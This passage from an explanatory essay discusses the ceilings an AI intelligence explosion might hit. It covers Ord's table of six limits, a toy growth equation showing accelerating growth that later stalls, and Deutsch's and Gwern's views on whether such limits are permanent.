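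*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) combines Lu's theorem with results on information and on checking self-modifying programs. It calls the combination a structural limit, but adds that this does not rule out growth in ability. A tool-maker that runs experiments, buys hardware and accepts imperfect tests can keep improving without contradicting any of these results.

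### Ceilings below the ultimate ones

Progress could still stop long before it reaches a limit set by physics or logic. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, roughly from the highest to the lowest. This table adds the last column to his list.

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything | Nothing |
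| Intelligence for given resources | The solar system has only one star | More energy and matter |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | A different kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may use its computing power poorly | A different kind of algorithm |
| Training data | The data lack information on many subjects, especially things that are hard to put into words | New observations |
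| The starting system | Its own weaknesses may stall it early | Help from outside, or a redesign it can manage itself |

A better tool could raise any of the four lowest ceilings, but the AI has to invent that tool while the ceiling still limits it. Eurisko, for example, could rewrite its own rules but still stalled, probably at the lowest ceiling. Ord concludes that an intelligence explosion might end well short of perfect rationality, and that different explosions might end at different levels.

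Accelerating growth doesn't show that a ceiling is far away. Ord suggests that a system might strain under its own growing size and complexity, with an effect that is tiny at first but later stops growth. Suppose dA/dt = 0.1A² − 0.001A³, where the second term represents this strain. When A is 1, it grows by about 10% a year. The growth rate rises to 250% a year when A is 50, then falls to zero as A approaches 100, so someone who observed only the first half would see growth speed up throughout.

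The physicist David Deutsch thinks no ceiling of this lower kind is permanent. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that anything the laws of physics allow is achievable with the right knowledge. If no amount of knowledge could bring about some change to the world, there would have to be a reason, and Deutsch says that reason would itself be a law of physics. On this view, the limits of silicon chips and neural networks are ordinary unsolved problems.

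Deutsch also thinks that people can already understand anything that can be understood, so an AI could exceed us only in speed and memory. Gwern gives a good reason to doubt that this distinction matters much. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might be able to understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist.

Deutsch's argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats the limits of today's methods as laws of nature. But it doesn't include an estimate of the time or resources needed to create the missing knowledge, so it is compatible even with growth as slow as in Yampolskiy's series of shrinking gains.
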